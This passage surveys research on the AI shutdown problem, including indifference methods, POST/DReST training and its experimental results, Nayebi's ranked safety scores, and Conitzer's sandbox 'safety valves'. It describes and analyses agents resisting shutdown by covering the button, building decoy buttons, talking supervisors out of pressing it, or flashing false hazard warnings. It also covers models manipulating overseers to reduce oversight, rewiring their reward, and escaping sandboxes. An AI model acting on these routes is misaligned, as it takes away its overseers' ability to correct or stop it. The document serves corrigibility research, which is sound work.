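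These robots bypass the human because doing so benefits the human, who loses control but is not worse off. This result requires the robot and the human to have exactly the same goal. Garber and colleagues also consider a user who infers nothing from being asked by the assistant. Better information can lead this user to make choices that fit less well with the assistant's, so the assistant could have an incentive to keep the user less informed.

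### Making corrigibility a constraint

None of the earlier methods guarantees shutdown instructability without strong assumptions, so Carey and Everitt propose *constrained optimisation*. The agent can pursue any reward, but it may choose only among shutdown instructable policies.

We can compare this method with the others using the warehouse example. For the path-specific objective, we assume the designers treat only one variable as delicate, whether the robot itself is running. For cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, we assume the supervisor loses far more from an unattended hazard than from a few missing parcels.

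| Method | Disables its button? | Builds a helper that nobody can stop? | Diverts the lamp's power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | No | Yes | Yes |
| Causal indifference | No | No | Yes |
| Path-specific objective | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Not if its beliefs are accurate and the supervisor is reliable | Not if its beliefs are accurate and the supervisor is reliable | Not if its beliefs are accurate and the supervisor is reliable |
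| Constrained optimisation | No | No | Not if the supervisor would then miss shutdowns that are needed |

Constrained optimisation does best here because we assumed that the robot can check the constraints, even though vigilance and caution depend on the supervisor's true utility. There may also be no policy that meets the constraints. For example, if tiredness might make the supervisor miss a necessary shutdown whatever the robot does, no policy that relies on the supervisor keeps them vigilant with probability 1. The designers would then have to accept a lower probability, and Carey and Everitt's proof would no longer apply.

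## Theorems and training methods based on the agent's preferences about shutdown

Carey and Everitt's proposed constraints refer to the supervisor's true utility, which designers may not know. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) instead considers only the preferences of a trained agent. He asks which preferences would lead it to interfere with its shutdown button, and whether an agent could be useful without them.

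### Prevent, leave or cause

Suppose the supervisor will press the parcel robot's shutdown button with probability 0.1 if the robot leaves the button alone. The robot can instead fit a cover that lowers the probability to 0.02, or flash a false hazard warning that raises it to 0.6. Thornley calls these three kinds of action Leave, Prevent and Cause, respectively. They differ only in the chance of a press, and the agent gives up nothing by taking any of them.

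If staying on is worth 20 parcels and being off is worth 0, Prevent is worth 19.6, Leave 18 and Cause 8, so the robot fits the cover. If being off is worth 25, the values are 20.1, 20.5 and 23, and the robot flashes the warning. This is the earlier button example with no penalty for disabling the button. Thornley's First Theorem extends the result to agents that don't maximise expected utility, provided they meet six conditions:

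- *Option Set Independence*: the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- *Backward Induction*: the agent predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account now.
- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation*: the agent doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to influence the button.
- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries*: if the agent is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind probability moving from one to the other.
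- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Better Chances*: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.

The three actions lead to the same two futures, one with the button pressed and one without. The agent doesn't care what it did to the button, so the actions differ for it only in how likely they make each future. By Better Chances, it picks the action that makes its preferred future most likely, even if its preference between continuing and stopping is slight.

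An agent that violated Backward Induction couldn't think one step ahead, and one that violated Better Chances would handle risk badly. The natural condition to give up is the agent's indifference to manipulating the button, since designers could train it to dislike doing so. Thornley doubts that this would be reliable. An agent that loses reward for blocking someone's way to the button may learn to avoid only that, and could still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. Its dislike could also be too weak to deter it when it meets an unusually good opportunity after training.

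### Why a useful agent has such preferences

The First Theorem doesn't apply to an agent that doesn't care whether it keeps running. Thornley's Second Theorem shows that such an agent is hard to build if its preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

His example is an agent that discovers facts. It can run for a short or a long time and find between 0 and 5 facts in either case, and for a given running time it prefers more facts. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 3 in a long one, then by Transitivity it must prefer 4 facts in a long run to 3 in a short one. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run.

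The Third Theorem concerns how much an agent will sacrifice to influence when it shuts down. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts in the second step than 50 in the first, and doesn't mind whether it shuts down now or after one more step in which it finds nothing. It will then give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step and find the 101. More patient agents will give up more, but an agent with no patience is of little use. In general, the theorem implies that for each trade of this kind, the agent will make some sacrifice either to prevent shutdown or to cause it. The theorem doesn't show which, so Thornley's results alone give no reason to expect agents to resist shutdown more than they seek it.

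### What a request changes

Thorstad objects that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when asked. He adds a stage to Thornley's model in which a person may request shutdown before the agent acts, and argues that the request changes two things.

Whether an agent prefers to be shut down depends partly on what it believes. Suppose running is worth 10 to a robot normally and −500 in a catastrophe, while being off is worth 0. If the robot thinks a catastrophe has a probability of 1 per cent, running has an expected value of 4.9, so it prefers to run. If an urgent request raises that probability to 5 per cent, the expected value falls to −15.5 and the robot prefers to be off. The First Theorem still applies, but now it implies that the robot will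 help to get itself switched off. The off-switch game is based on this reasoning.

The other is what the agent's options involve. Continuing to run means disobeying someone only if they have asked the agent to shut down. An agent that cares about people's wishes will therefore no longer be indifferent to manipulating the shutdown button, which violates one of the six conditions.

These two changes don't protect the supervisor equally well. A robot that learns about catastrophes from shutdown requests has a reason to want the supervisor to make them, but one that merely dislikes disobedience may prefer running unasked to stopping when asked, and would then gain by preventing the request. Thorstad's definition of the shutdown problem rules out preventing requests, so a dislike of disobedience isn't enough to solve it.

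Both changes also presuppose an agent that already cares about what people want or about the harm they fear. Thorstad acknowledges that defenders of the theorem could object to this, but says they would have to state and support the assumption that agents lack such concern. He thinks an agent that doesn't always do what we want is very different from one that causes a catastrophe after emphatic warnings. That is a fair reply to anyone who uses the theorem to predict catastrophe, but it is less helpful to a designer who wants a shutdown button in case the agent turns out not to care about people.

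### Preferences only between histories of the same length

Thornley proposes giving up the completeness condition. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-authored, calls the resulting pattern Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is the agent's whole history of states and actions up to shutdown. The agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

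This lack of preference differs from indifference. If the fact-finding agent were indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 3 in a long one, a fourth fact in either run would make it prefer that run. A POST agent would still have no preference, because it doesn't rank short runs against long ones. Under Cullen and colleagues' behavioural definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. When a POST agent knows what every action leads to, it therefore picks a length at random and then does as well as it can for that length.

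Such an agent would delay its own shutdown some of the time, so the case for its safety depends on what it does under uncertainty. Cullen and colleagues cite a proof by Thornley that POST, together with other conditions, implies a rule called *Neutrality+*. Let u(X | l) be the utility of option X if the history turns out to have length l. If X and Y give some probability to the same finite set of lengths, the agent chooses X whenever

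Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

where each sum runs over those lengths. An expected-utility maximiser would weight each term by its probability. Without the weights, the agent gains nothing by making a longer history more likely.

A test question in a later account of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* shows the difference. A model writing a speech has a 60 per cent chance of being shut down early, when the speech would score 4, and a 40 per cent chance of being shut down late, when the speech would score 9. The model can spend time changing these chances to 30 and 70 per cent, but this lowers the scores to 3 and 8.

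| | Leave the chances alone | Pay to change them |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 6.0 | **6.5** |
| Sum used by Neutrality+ | **13** | 11 |

The rule resembles Taylor's causal indifference and has a similar weakness, because an agent that follows it would still divert the hazard lamp's power for an extra parcel. The agent won't give up anything to avoid shutdown or to keep its supervisor informed.

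### A reward for varying the length

To train a POST agent, designers put it through the same task many times without letting it remember which lengths it chose before. They use a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a history of that length. Dividing by m keeps the agent from earning more for a long history just because it contains more coins. The other factor shrinks each time the agent repeats a length.

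With two rounds, two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that always collects everything it can earns 1 in the first round. In the second, it earns about 0.95 if it repeats its choice of length and 1.05 if it switches. An agent that always picks the same length gets about 1.95 in total, while one that picks by tossing a fair coin averages just over 2. The agent can't earn more by alternating on purpose, because it doesn't know which length it chose in the first round.

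Researchers score the result on two measures. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each with equal probability and 0 if it always chooses the same one. *Usefulness* is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given its chosen length. Cullen and colleagues report an earlier proof that any policy that maximises expected DReST reward over more than one round also maximises both measures. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a policy or that the behaviour will carry over to new tasks.

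### What the experiments found

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents with DReST and found that they learned to be useful and neutral. Each agent stored its policy in a table and learned to navigate a single gridworld, so the results couldn't show whether the behaviour would generalise.

Cullen and colleagues used two policy-gradient methods, A2C and PPO, to train neural-network agents on 976 grids, then tested them on 200 grids they hadn't seen. Each grid had coins and a button that delayed shutdown. The researchers also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice descriptions of similar grids. The later account covers two larger models, which chose between ways of finishing tasks such as writing a policy memo.

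| Agent | Comparison | Neutrality: comparison | Neutrality: DReST | Usefulness: comparison | Usefulness: DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| A2C | Ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | Before training | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before training | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

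Cullen and colleagues were surprised that the DReST agents were more useful than agents with the ordinary reward in the new grids, although the ordinary agents did better on the training grids. They suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting to the training grids. If so, the advantage may shrink when ordinary agents train on more varied tasks.

High neutrality shows that the agent has learned the behaviour that the reward encourages, but it does not show that the agent will not interfere with its own shutdown. Cullen and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B 100 questions in which it could gain expected reward by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. The version trained with the ordinary reward did so 91 per cent of the time, and the DReST version did so 47 per cent of the time. But there were only two options, so a model that had learned to choose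 at random would score about 50 per cent.

The later account of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* uses a better test of 500 questions like the one about the speech. Training reduced the average probability of paying to influence shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing at random can't explain this, because it would have raised Llama's probability towards 0.5. The share of questions on which paying was Qwen's most likely answer fell from 59 per cent to under 1 per cent.

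This is the best evidence so far that POST training carries over to uncertain situations, but Neutrality+ requires a probability of zero. If Qwen sampled its answers from these probabilities, it would still give something up to influence its shutdown about three times in ten. The models were also answering questions about shutdown, not working on tasks that a shutdown would interrupt.

Thornley hopes that POST can serve as a backstop when an agent's other preferences are wrong. Training might fail to instil POST for the same reasons it failed to instil the right goals. But he expects POST to be easier to instil, because the length of a history is simple to observe and reward correctly, whereas button manipulation takes many forms. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well POST and other conditions generalise.

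### What neutrality costs

Thorstad argues that POST makes agents perform worse. In his example, a history lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the delay button. Suppose the agent can collect one coin in two steps or two coins in five. A standard agent presses the button and collects two coins. A neutral agent presses it half of the time and averages 1.5 coins. Both agents have a usefulness of 1, because each collects every coin it can reach in a history of the length it chose.

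If the longer history offered 100 coins, the standard agent would collect 100 and the neutral agent 50.5 on average. Thorstad says that the loss can grow without limit, which is true of the number of coins. As a share of the standard agent's total, the loss can't exceed half when there are two equally likely lengths, but it could approach 90 per cent with ten.

He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they shouldn't pay their taxes because they would be better off keeping their money whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores how not paying affects their chance of going to jail. A neutral agent likewise ignores how its actions affect how long it runs.

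Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday one, but argue that deployed agents would face uncertainty and follow Neutrality+ instead of choosing at random. In the speech example, the loss is then half a point out of 6.5. An agent that can't affect its running time loses nothing, so supervisors who want the five-step history can set that length themselves and get both coins. The loss remains where only the agent can tell that more time is worth giving something up for. Cullen and colleagues haven't yet measured this loss in realistic work.

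The tax example does show a tradeoff for designers, because any agent that never sacrifices anything to influence its shutdown must forgo the benefits of doing so, including the harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the agent would otherwise be to resist shutdown, so Thorstad wants better evidence about resistance before developers accept the tradeoff.

### Ranked safety values

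POST changes which histories an agent can compare but still trains it with one reward. Nayebi argues that a single stream of reward can't make an agent corrigible in general. The proof concerns agents that maximise total discounted reward in environments where shutting down leads to a reward of 0 for ever, the agent can rewire its reward to a constant more than twice any reward it could otherwise get, and some states that people consider catastrophic still give positive reward. Nayebi shows that no single reward function meets all of Soares and colleagues' requirements across such environments.

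For example, suppose the parcel robot earns at most 1 a minute and could rewire itself to earn 3. With γ = 0.9, it can earn at most 10 by working and 27 by rewiring, and shutdown is worth 0. If it earns 0.5 a minute while blocking a fire exit, continuing is worth 5, which is also more than shutdown.

These conclusions depend on assuming that the agent can tamper with its own reward, that this reward fails to penalise disasters, and that the agent cares about the reward it will receive. An agent that judged its plans by its current reward function, as in Everitt and colleagues' designs, would have no such reason to rewire itself.

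Nayebi's alternative gives the agent five scores, from the most to the least important:

1. *Deference*: waiting for the human's decision scores 1, while acting without permission or switching itself off scores −1.
2. *Switch access*: the agent loses points for changing the chance that its off switch works.
3. *Truthfulness*: the agent scores 1 if everything it tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
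4. *Low impact*: the agent loses points for changing how well various other goals could be achieved.
5. *Task*: the ordinary reward, kept within fixed limits.

The weights have to be far enough apart that gains on lower-weighted terms can't make up for a loss of deference. Suppose they are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. An agent that acts without permission loses 20 points and can regain at most 19 (12 from truthfulness, 5 from low impact and 2 from the task), so it waits for permission.

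Nayebi proves that with suitable weights, every optimal assistant in a one-round off-switch game waits, keeps the switch working and tells the truth. Unlike the robots in Garber and colleagues' version of the game, it does so whatever the human knows, because its objective directly rewards waiting. Always waiting can leave the user worse off, though. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, the user does better when the assistant sometimes acts without asking.

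The one-round design works because the weighted total rewards deference directly and because the game has no option to rewire. Keeping five separate scores can't be the reason, since the total combines them into a single number. For longer tasks, in which agents may also create other agents, Nayebi bounds the probability of a safety violation when the scores are learned imperfectly.

In the one-round version, the bound is proportional to the agent's planning error plus four times the largest error in its learned total score over all possible histories. A model that is accurate on average can still have a large error in a rare situation, and rare situations are where people are most likely to need the off switch. Nayebi accepts that learning accurate scores from enough varied data is the main problem left. The support for the design consists of proofs about agents that have largely solved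 this problem.

### Shutdown as the goal

Thornley counts an agent that tries to cause its own shutdown as a failure. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers deliberately building such an agent, an idea he credits to earlier work by Jarryd Martin and colleagues and by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson. The system's main goal is to be shut down, and its task comes second. A system too weak to reach its off switch does its task, while one powerful enough to be dangerous can reach the switch and turns itself off.

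To arrange this, Conitzer puts the system inside two nested sandboxes. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, and a system that escapes it finds a simple shutdown button. Every worrying ability should provide a way out of the inner sandbox. For instance, developers who worry about unrestricted internet access can set up a public web page that shuts the system down as soon as it visits. If they worry about manipulation, they can add puzzles about other people's thoughts that are easier than manipulating someone.

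Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers who use this method will never create a dangerous system. It assumes that for every dangerous level of ability there is a lower level at which four things hold:

- A system with that much ability can escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers will test a system between the two levels before they try a stronger one.
- That system will immediately escape and press the button.
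- Developers will then stop building stronger systems.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions, which Conitzer presents mainly to show how many conditions must be met. The third requires training to give the system exactly the goal its designers intended, and the difficulty of doing that is why people want an off switch. The fourth may be the least realistic, since a company whose product keeps switching itself off could strengthen the inner sandbox instead.

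A system with this goal could also shut itself down in harmful ways, for example by destroying much else along with itself or by first building other systems to make sure it stays off. Conitzer suggests telling it to stop quickly and with little effect on the world, but designers would have to specify what that means.

He is less worried that the system would neglect its task while looking for a way out. If each puzzle is one that the system solves quickly or not at all, its best plan is to give up early and start work. Such puzzles would also reduce the risk that people depend on a system for years before it finds the button.

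Conitzer reports no experiments, and a test would have to include systems that fail to escape. If such a system could do enough damage through its conversations with people to make them switch it off, it would have a reason to do that damage. Its inner sandbox would be too strong by Conitzer's standard, but the developers might find that out only from the damage.
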